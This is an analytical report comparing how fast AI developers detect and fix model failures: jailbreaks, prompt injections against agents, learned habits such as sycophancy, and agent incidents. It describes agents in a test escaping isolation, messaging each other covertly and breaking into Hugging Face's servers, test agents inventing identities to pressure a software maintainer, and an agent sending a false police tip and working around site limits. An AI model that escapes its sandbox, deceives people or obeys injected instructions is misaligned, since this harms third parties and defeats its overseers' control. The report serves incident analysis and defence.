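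Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole AI API keys, which let a company's software use a model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This is one of the few durations disclosed, but it covers the misuse itself, not the time Anthropic took to respond after noticing it. Misuse of a stolen key may be hard to spot because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. Revoking the key is a narrower fix than banning the account, which would also punish a victim of the theft.

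Three weeks is a long time compared with the attacks. In one intrusion, the attackers went from a stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Only a safeguard that acted during those hours, such as a refusal or a classifier, could have protected that victim, although a ban the next day could have protected the attackers' next target. Against attacks this fast, a classifier already in place is more useful than a quick response afterwards.

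Attackers can also automate their response to defences. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test its malware against security products and keep rebuilding it until the products no longer detected it. Someone who did the same with jailbreaks could make a classifier update obsolete very quickly. However, the attacker would have to test each new prompt on the developer's servers, which would give the developer a chance to notice the pattern and ban the account.

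The only misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models that Anthropic described was one case of distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train another. Anthropic therefore reported no hacking campaign that used the June jailbreak. This modestly supports its view that the jailbreak was minor, although Anthropic couldn't have reported a campaign it failed to detect.

In an older case, an attacker used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data and extort at least 17 organisations, according to Particle News's summary of Anthropic's August 2025 threat report. Anthropic banned the accounts and deployed a custom classifier to catch similar activity. The ban stopped one attacker, while the classifier could stop others who copied the method. The summary gives no date for either measure.

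OpenAI's threat reports have similar gaps. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that produced social media posts about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI banned both groups by the end of June 2026, but the report doesn't give the detection or ban dates and mentions no change to a classifier.

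A classifier that blocked complaints about electricity prices would also have silenced the many people with legitimate reasons to complain. The evidence against these accounts came from their wider behaviour, such as writing prompts in Chinese for comments in the voice of Americans and uploading work reports about running covert accounts. ChatGPT did refuse to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, so its existing safeguards stopped some of the work.

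Sometimes detection depends on another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp and disrupted the network "earlier this year". Response time could be measured from when the scammers first used ChatGPT, when WhatsApp noticed them or when OpenAI received the lead, but OpenAI dates none of these events. A ban may also move the activity elsewhere instead of stopping it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation.

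### A pause in releases until the classifiers improve

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He explained that its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

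On the same day, 30 November, Amodei announced a separate delay to training, which some news coverage confused with the release pause. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks and that no specific incident prompted the delay. Johnson treats the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, but the release pause Amodei describes has no fixed length and lasts until the classifiers improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause in general release.

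Here, a runtime-level fix takes longer than a launch schedule allows. Teaching a classifier to recognise one reported technique can take less than a day, as Sangfor's updates did. Making it reliable enough for a more capable model is a much broader task, because the developer must prepare for attacks that nobody has reported yet. A more capable model can also do more harm when an attack gets through, so a miss rate that was acceptable for the previous model may be too high for the next.

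Pausing a model before release is far less disruptive than withdrawing it afterwards. The public can't jailbreak it without access, and no business depends on it yet. Future users still go without the model's benefits during the pause, and Anthropic loses revenue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI's risks depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. How well this pause protects people will depend on whether Anthropic keeps to its standard as the delay becomes more expensive.

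### The dates that developers give and leave out

Of the cases below, only the Fable 5 shutdown has a known time for both its start and its end.

| Case | Route | Start | End | Missing dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 shutdown | Policy change | Government order, 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 | Users lose access, about 10 p.m. the same day | Amazon's report to Anthropic |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | Classifier update | Amazon's report, by 12 June 2026 | Return to public use, 1 July 2026 | Start and end of classifier training; end of government testing |
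| Atlas prompt injections | Model-level and runtime-level fixes | Internal discovery | All users have the new model by 22 December 2025 | Discovery; training; start and end of rollout |
| Attack class found by an early GPT-Red | Model-level fix | Internal discovery | General release of GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | Discovery; start of corrective training |
| Vending machine agent | New safeguards of an unstated kind | Disclosure, by 15 July 2026 | Still open on 15 July 2026 | Disclosure; fix in use |
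| Anthropic's misuse cases | Account bans, then stronger safeguards | Detection | Disruption between December 2025 and August 2026 | Detection, bans and safeguard changes in most cases |
| Influence campaigns on ChatGPT | Account bans | Detection | Bans by June 2026 | Detection; bans |
| Scam network on ChatGPT | Disruption of an unstated kind | Lead from WhatsApp | Disruption between January and July 2026 | Lead; disruption |
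| Anthropic's release pause | Policy change until classifiers improve | Decision, by 30 November 2026 | Still open on 30 November 2026 | Decision; end of the pause |

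## Laboratory disclosures about learned habits and unsanctioned actions

Developers have also disclosed failures that no attacker caused, such as odd habits models picked up in training and actions nobody asked for. OpenAI has documented the timing of several of these cases better than that of its jailbreak fixes.

### How goblins got into OpenAI's models

OpenAI took months to trace one of the most harmless habits, its models' tendency to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, often where they added nothing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal tics. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch,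 and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look alarming at the time, and OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt to fix the habit then.

GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins much more often. This time OpenAI investigated the cause and found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 66.7% of the mentions but only 2.5% of the replies. Mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy replies as in others. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

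That reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet the habit spread to replies without it. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. Some highly rewarded replies contained creature words, developers reused such replies as examples in later training, and the resulting models used the words more often. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

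OpenAI responded with three changes.

| Change | Kind of fix | Date | What it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | Policy change | Mid-March 2026 | ChatGPT users who had chosen it |
| Removing the reward and filtering the training data | Model-level fix | Not given | Models that started training later |
| Telling the model not to bring up goblins | Policy change | During testing of GPT-5.5, by 29 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex |

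The first fix came about four months after the first sign of the habit. OpenAI first had to notice that the habit was growing and find out why, and making the change took hardly any of that time. After linking the habit to the Nerdy personality, OpenAI could retire that personality without any training, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. But a third of the mentions had come from replies that didn't use the personality, so retiring it could not have fixed the problem completely.

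The model-level fix addressed the cause, but it came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found it. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. A correction to the training data has to be ready when training starts, which may be months before the model's release. If it isn't ready by then, users have to wait for the model after next unless the developer does extra training on the current one.

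OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and adding a line to the prompt reduced the mentions. The habit remains in the weights, though, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the goblins back. OpenAI doesn't report how often a model trained on the filtered data mentions goblins, so the model-level change isn't yet a verified fix.

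### A flattering update and its rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI took five days to remove a more serious habit from GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI gave the dates for its sycophantic GPT-4o update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The prompt edit therefore came about three days after the rollout began, and the model-level fix about five days after.

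Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the favourable results.

The trial with users was a poor way to catch this failure because people often like being agreed with. The training had a similar weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Several other changes in the same update had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, and it suspects that the combination made the model more sycophantic.

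A developer can roll back a model before knowing what caused the failure, which is the main reason a rollback can be so much faster than other model-level fixes. OpenAI could restore the old weights on Monday and work out the cause afterwards, but it couldn't have removed the goblin reward without finding it first.

Rollback works only if a good earlier version exists. The previous GPT-4o had been in use a few days before, so users lost little by going back to it. When OpenAI traced the habit of using goblin metaphors, it had been growing since at least GPT-5.1. Users would have lost months of improvements by returning to an older model, all to fix a minor fault. Slow detection delays the fix and also makes rollback less attractive, because more versions share the fault and users have more to lose.

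A rollback works only if the earlier version is good enough to use, though it may still have the fault. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced but didn't say it was free of sycophancy. For a lasting fix, OpenAI still had to change its training and add sycophancy to the tests a model must pass before release.

### A cautious prompt that training replaced

If no good earlier version exists, a prompt can reduce the problem until a better model is ready. OpenAI's prompts cautioning against overwriting users' files did this until GPT-5.6.

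The test for this failure shows why the prompts were only a stopgap. OpenAI gives the agent a task in an environment that contains a user's own changes, placed where the agent is likely to overwrite them. An agent that does nothing would get a perfect score for avoiding overwrites, and a prompt that makes the agent very cautious can push it toward doing nothing. OpenAI therefore also uses a combined score, which requires the agent to finish the task and leave the user's changes alone.

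OpenAI had tested earlier models with the cautionary prompts in place, so the prompts may have raised GPT-5.5's scores, which Sol roughly matched. If so, the training replaced nearly all of the prompts' benefit. The smaller models, Terra and Luna, generally did worse than Sol at finishing complex tasks without such conflicts, so the training may have replaced less of the benefit for them.

Training Sol not to overwrite files doesn't teach it restraint in general. It still oversteps its users' intentions in other ways, and a prompt that urged caution may have been suppressing several of these habits. A developer that removes a stopgap such as this prompt should therefore retest related behaviour as well as the failure it was meant to prevent.

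### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The delay matters more when an agent is acting on other people's systems, because the agent can do more damage every hour. The developer has to detect the activity, contain it by stopping the agents and cutting off their access, and then make a lasting repair to whatever allowed it. In the Hugging Face case, which led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks, these stages took very different lengths of time.

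In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the test's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first signs to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent used an internal service to leave a message for other agents. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour. The team's observations didn't lead to a wider response.

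OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes another missed chance to intervene. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident only after the agents' activity knocked out the internal service on 4 July. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used.

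OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, so the repair stopped some requests. But the agents found another way through and were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the service came online.

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's next alert came eight days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Detection took 68 days counting from the first message between agents, or 22 days counting from the alert that the on-call staff set aside. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which covered about 1,200 agents between 7 and 13 July, the dates OpenAI had set as the scope of the incident. Those dates are reasonable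 for studying the break-in, but a count starting on 7 July would leave out most of the time in which OpenAI could have prevented it.

#### Who detected the break-in

The companies' accounts of detection differ in emphasis. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had found the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring but didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on Hugging Face's systems.

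OpenAI's later technical report makes its discovery look less impressive. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own research systems, and nobody there connected it with Hugging Face until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face got confirmation of OpenAI's involvement about ten days after the intrusion.

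Both companies detected something, but Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack on its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses more on the signals that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response, but says that the significance of the agents' messages wasn't apparent to the leaders handling the July outage. Responders had identified those messages on 27 June, so the information seems not to have reached the people in the company who needed it.

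#### Containment and repair on each side

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' first action in the intrusion was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and their last was at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut their network access. Tom's Hardware reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, so detection took roughly two and a half days and containment another two.

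By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing credentials more widely. It had also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day, including the weekend, when the agents had done much of their work.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with other companies' commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would usually have taken.

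OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after its alert. That was fast compared with the weeks of missed signals, but too slow to stop the agents from reading 956 stored secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud services two hours and forty minutes after the alert. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped another, lightly used copy, so full containment took ten days.

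OpenAI locked away this research model's weights and stopped training models derived from them, rather than trying to repair the model for further use. That was easier than withdrawing a product, because the public had never used the model. Rolling back to an earlier version would have been less certain to work. The more serious forms of unauthorised communication had increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, so OpenAI would have had to establish which earlier version was safe.

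A lasting fix has to address both the environment and the model. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. On 26 August, 38 days after the alert, some research was resuming under tighter isolation and monitoring, while other work was waiting for upgrades. OpenAI had also begun changing how it trains new models. Its new training environments teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and keep to the original task. Its graders reward them for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

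That last change follows from what the agents were working on. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Removing impossible tasks would take much less time than retraining a model, but OpenAI can't always tell which tasks are impossible, and agents will also meet some in ordinary use.

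Prompts and surrounding software could also have helped a great deal. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's production set-up reduced the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If 600 of 1,200 agents would otherwise have attacked, a hundredfold reduction would leave six. But any of those six could have shared a discovery with the others, so even a reduction that large is a weak substitute for isolation when many agents can communicate.

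### The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) contained a similar incident within about an hour of detecting it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers, so these agents didn't have to escape from anything.

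In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions involving real people, organisations or services. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

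The activity began on 25 July and went undetected for up to three days. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and the evaluation team started reviewing the agent's work within minutes. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Elsewhere, AISI counts that hour from its discovery of the agents' behaviour, but the two events were so close together that this barely changes the containment time.

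AISI stopped the evaluation quickly partly because no customers depended on the agents and it could end every run without first establishing which agents had misbehaved. It was slow to detect the activity because its monitoring looked for general signs of a security problem rather than for agents that went beyond their task.

AISI's lasting repairs are all at runtime. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the task. Such mistakes can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

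AISI can't retrain the models, and their developers learned of the problem later than AISI did. OpenAI learned on 3 August, six days after AISI's alert, that Sol had been involved (OpenAI, 2026). Any retraining in response to those two actions could start only then. OpenAI also points out that the instructions listed forbidden systems but didn't explain what the agents could do on the open internet. AISI regards this as a possible contributing cause. Clearer instructions would be a quick policy change, but an agent that invents identities to deceive a maintainer may not reliably obey them.

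On 29 July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that a model had attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test. It has since corrected the problems it found. OpenAI doesn't date the attack, so the time to detection is unknown.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic took much longer to disclose some of its cases. On 9 October 2026, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on the sites. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

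In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. That delay includes the time Anthropic took to tell the police, so detection alone may have taken less time. When the police heard, there was little left to contain, because the form had already been submitted and the site had marked the tip as spam.

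Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This policy change stops agents from submitting forms on real websites during evaluations, whatever their reasons. But it is a stopgap, because Anthropic needs to know how its agents behave on the live web. It also doesn't cover internal use, where some of the unintended actions took place.

A classifier can be more selective. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that monitors for a model aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects such an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so containment doesn't have to wait for someone to read the alert. The classifier might still have missed the false tip, because an agent that has permission to browse and fills in a form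 on an ordinary website isn't trying to escape or gaining unexpected internet access.

### Whether detection or repair took longer

| Incident | Time to detection | From detection to containment | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research systems | 68 days from the first message between agents | 5.5 hours until OpenAI began stopping runs; 10 days until it stopped the last known copy | Unfinished after 38 days |
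| Hugging Face's servers | About 2.5 days | About 2 days | Entry points closed within 3 days of the last action |
| AISI's evaluation | Up to 3 days | About 1 hour | Unfinished when AISI published its account |
| Anthropic's false police tip | Up to about 2 months | Unknown | Live access suspended by 9 October; no permanent repair dated |

Detection took longer than containment in each case with known times, though only slightly at Hugging Face. Lasting repair is harder to compare because most of it was unfinished. By 4 August, a week after the alert, AISI's repair had already taken longer than its detection. OpenAI's repair may also take longer than the 68 days it spent on detection, especially if the new training has to wait for another model. Hugging Face finished its most urgent repairs quickly because it was fixing ordinary software flaws.

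OpenAI noticed the learned habit of mentioning goblins soon after GPT-5.1 came out, but took about four months to find the cause. With GPT-4o, it detected the problem in about three days and finished the rollback two days later. Faster training would have made little difference to either delay.

Existing technology may be enough to improve detection. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but hadn't applied them to the ExploitGym runs. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since learning what the agents did. Still, extending an existing monitor to more runs is much quicker than building a new one.

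OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied on 19 July and someone had responded at once, the runs would have stopped by about 12:35, two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets. The rule could have helped far more on 27 June, when responders had confirmed that the activity was real. They would have had to stop the run two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

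## Outside researchers' reports and their dated timelines

Developers seldom date each step of a fix, but security companies, rival developers and government testers commonly publish the day they reported a flaw and the day the developer fixed it. Many of these groups sell security products or compete with the developer, so they have reasons to make a flaw sound serious, but the developer could easily dispute a false date.

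Outside researchers report two kinds of fault. One is an ordinary bug in the software around the model, which a programmer can find and correct. The other is a failure of the model's judgement, where the model does something it should have recognised as wrong, such as obeying instructions in a stranger's email. Many attacks on agents exploit both.

### Two fixes within days

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined two ordinary software flaws with a prompt injection, and OpenAI stopped it within one business day. The attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. It only worked if every part did, so OpenAI could have stopped it by repairing the software, without making the agent better at spotting hostile instructions. OpenAI doesn't say which part it fixed.

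The next fastest fix was for what was purely a code bug. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes AgentForger, a flaw in the ChatGPT feature that lets employees build agents connected to their email and files. The feature followed instructions in a link as soon as an employee clicked it, so an attacker could create an agent with the employee's access and no approval prompts. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* dates the fix to 8 June.

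Those four days ran from a Thursday to a Monday, so the fix took two business days. The CAISI fix could have taken three calendar days if it began on a Friday, so the two cases may be closer than they look. Removing the faulty part of the link wouldn't have deleted any agents that attackers had already created, so exposure can continue after a fix.

OpenAI's work with the UK's AISI took much longer. From May to August 2025, AISI searched for universal jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI corrected some product settings and account enforcement, and trained its classifiers further. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards much stronger but could still find universal jailbreaks using sophisticated techniques. Developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI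 would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished. OpenAI doesn't say how long each fix took.

### Agents that obey what they read

Prompt injections that depend mainly on the model's judgement have also taken longer to fix. ShadowLeak, for example, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can read a user's inbox. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the agent would send personal data to the attacker when the user asked for a summary. The security company Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. Radware gives 3 September as the day OpenAI told it about the fix. The fix therefore took at most about 50 days if counted to early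 August, or 77 days if counted to 3 September.

OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, but Radware found a way to leak data without altering any address. Radware reported this second attack, ZombieAgent, in September, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* dates the patch to 16 December, 181 days after the ShadowLeak report. The first fix had blocked one way of leaking data, but the agent could still follow an attacker's instructions as if they came from its user.

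Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security found in January 2025 and reported to Microsoft. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called this very slow. He said one reason was that the flaw was so new that Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain it to them. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered related problems in May, and TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that these delayed the April patch.

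Novelty is a less convincing explanation for two later Copilot cases. The security company Varonis reported Reprompt on 31 August 2025, more than two months after EchoLeak became public. Red Hot Cyber reports that Microsoft distributed a fix on 13 January 2026, 135 days after Varonis's report. Varonis reported another flaw, CoSnitch, in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026, according to the United Nations University. That fix took 230 to 260 days. CoSnitch let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they remained even after a password change. A patch that only blocked new instructions would leave the old ones in place.

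Apple's case involved a model that runs on phones and computers. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes an attack that got past both the model's own guardrails and the filters around it in 76 of 100 tests. RSAC, which runs a large security conference, estimated that between 100,000 and a million people used apps that exposed them to the attack. RSAC told Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple included protections in version 26.4 of its operating systems. AppleInsider covered the research on 9 April 2026, so the fix took at most 176 days to become available, though people who haven't installed the update are still exposed.

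### First fixes that failed

Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* gives an unusually complete timeline of Perplexity's attempts to fix a flaw that let its Comet browser obey instructions hidden in a web page. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for Brave, the maker of a competing browser, reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but they found it incomplete the next day. On 13 August, their tests indicated that the flaw was gone. After publishing the details on 20 August, they discovered that similar attacks still worked and reported the problem again. Perplexity's patch latency could therefore be two days, 19 days or still unknown, depending on how much testing a fix must pass.

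Perplexity also needed two attempts to stop a calendar invitation from making Comet read private files on the user's computer. Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity blocked the agent from opening local files on its own. According to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*, Zenity found a way around the block on 27 January 2026. Perplexity patched the bypass on 11 February, 112 days after the first report, and Zenity confirmed two days later that its attack no longer worked. Removing a permission can be a lasting fix, but only if the developer closes every route to the same files.

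Anthropic also only partly fixed ClaudeBleed, a flaw that let a malicious browser extension send commands to Claude for Chrome as if they came from the user. The security company LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic replied a day later that it already knew about it. Anthropic therefore had more time to fix it than LayerX's dates suggest. On 6 May Anthropic added new approval steps, but LayerX could still take over the agent in some situations.

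Another company, Manifold Security, reported the problem in May. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Anthropic closed Manifold's reports as resolved, but a short script still got around the protection on 15 July. Anthropic had restricted which commands the extension accepted but didn't reliably check who sent them. The Cloud Security Alliance describes ClaudeBleed as closed, but Manifold's case shows that closing a report doesn't necessarily mean the fix has been verified.

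### The range and median

| Flaw | Main fault | Reported | Fixed | Days | Change made | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent | Code and judgement | About July 2025 | Within one business day | 1 business day | Not given | OpenAI |
| AgentForger, ChatGPT | Code | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 4 | Removed part of a link | Zenity; SecurityWeek |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | Judgement | 18 June 2025 | By early August 2025 | About 50 at most | Restricted web addresses | The Record |
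| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Judgement | September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 77–106 | Patch | eWeek; TechRadar |
| Local files, Comet | Judgement and code | 22 October 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 112 | Blocked file access | VPNCentral |
| Reprompt, Copilot | Code and judgement | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 | Monthly software update | Red Hot Cyber |
| EchoLeak, Copilot | Judgement | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | About 150 | Product update | Goldman |
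| Apple Intelligence | Judgement | 15 October 2025 | By 9 April 2026 | At most 176 | Operating system update | RSAC; AppleInsider |
| CoSnitch, Copilot | Judgement | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230–260 | Patch | UNU |
| Hidden instructions, Comet | Judgement | 25 July 2025 | Still open after 20 August 2025 | More than 26 (censored) | At least one partial fix | Chaikin and Sahib |
| ClaudeBleed, Claude for Chrome | Code | 27 April 2026 | Still open on 15 July 2026 | More than 79 (censored) | Added approval steps | CyberScoop; Malwarebytes |

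The nine completed fixes took from one business day to at least 230 days. Their median is 112 days if Apple's fix took the full 176 days, and it remains 112 when the two censored cases are included using the Kaplan–Meier estimator. The median would be less than 100 days if each fix were timed only to the developer's first attempt.

Eleven cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and they come from products with very different release systems. The table also has no dated Google case, so it gives no evidence of how quickly Google fixes agents.

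### Why some code bugs are quicker to fix

The two fastest fixes involved code bugs, while the quickest known fix for a failure of judgement alone took up to about 50 days. But the type of fault doesn't fully explain the difference in speed. ClaudeBleed was a failure to check who was sending commands, a familiar kind of software flaw, and it was still open after 79 days.

AgentForger and Reprompt are an even closer comparison because both began with a link that supplied instructions to the AI. OpenAI fixed AgentForger in four days, while Microsoft took 135 days to fix Reprompt. Microsoft may have wanted to preserve the feature, since developers and users rely on such links to fill in prompts automatically, according to Varonis, quoted in Windows Central. Reprompt also bypassed Copilot's safeguards, so Microsoft may have had more to fix. The monthly update schedule alone can't explain the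 delay, because waiting for the next update adds about a month at most.

A code bug is easiest to fix when the developer can delete the faulty feature and few people will miss it. OpenAI could do this with AgentForger. But an email assistant has to read emails from strangers, and attackers can reach it through those emails. Gruss told Goldman that agents are vulnerable because they handle trusted and untrusted text together. Gruss thinks fixing this requires either separate controls for each weakness or a new design.

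Most of the changes in the table with known details are runtime controls outside the model, such as restrictions on web addresses or files, even where the underlying problem is the model's judgement. The table therefore gives almost no evidence about how long it takes to retrain a deployed agent after an outside report. Developers often choose these controls over retraining, perhaps because blocking the agent from sending data out can make a successful injection much less harmful, even if the model still follows the injected instructions.

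### Reports that stay private

Many researchers publish only after the developer has fixed the flaw. Aim, for example, waited for Microsoft to fix EchoLeak. This protects users, but it keeps the slowest fixes out of public data the longest. Suppose researchers send a developer ten reports on 1 January. The developer fixes five after 30 days and five after 300, and each researcher publishes when the fix is ready. On 1 July, only the first five reports would be public, and their median fix time would be 30 days.

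Statisticians call this truncation. It is worse than censoring because outsiders don't know the missing cases exist, so the Kaplan–Meier estimator can't include them. In the example, the median would stay at 30 days until the slow fixes appeared in late October.

Some researchers publish flaws that remain open, as Manifold did, often because they disagree with the developer about whether the flaw is fixed. Developers also have a reason to publicise their fastest responses. These habits could make fixes look slower or faster than they usually are, but the delay in publishing slow fixes probably has a larger effect.

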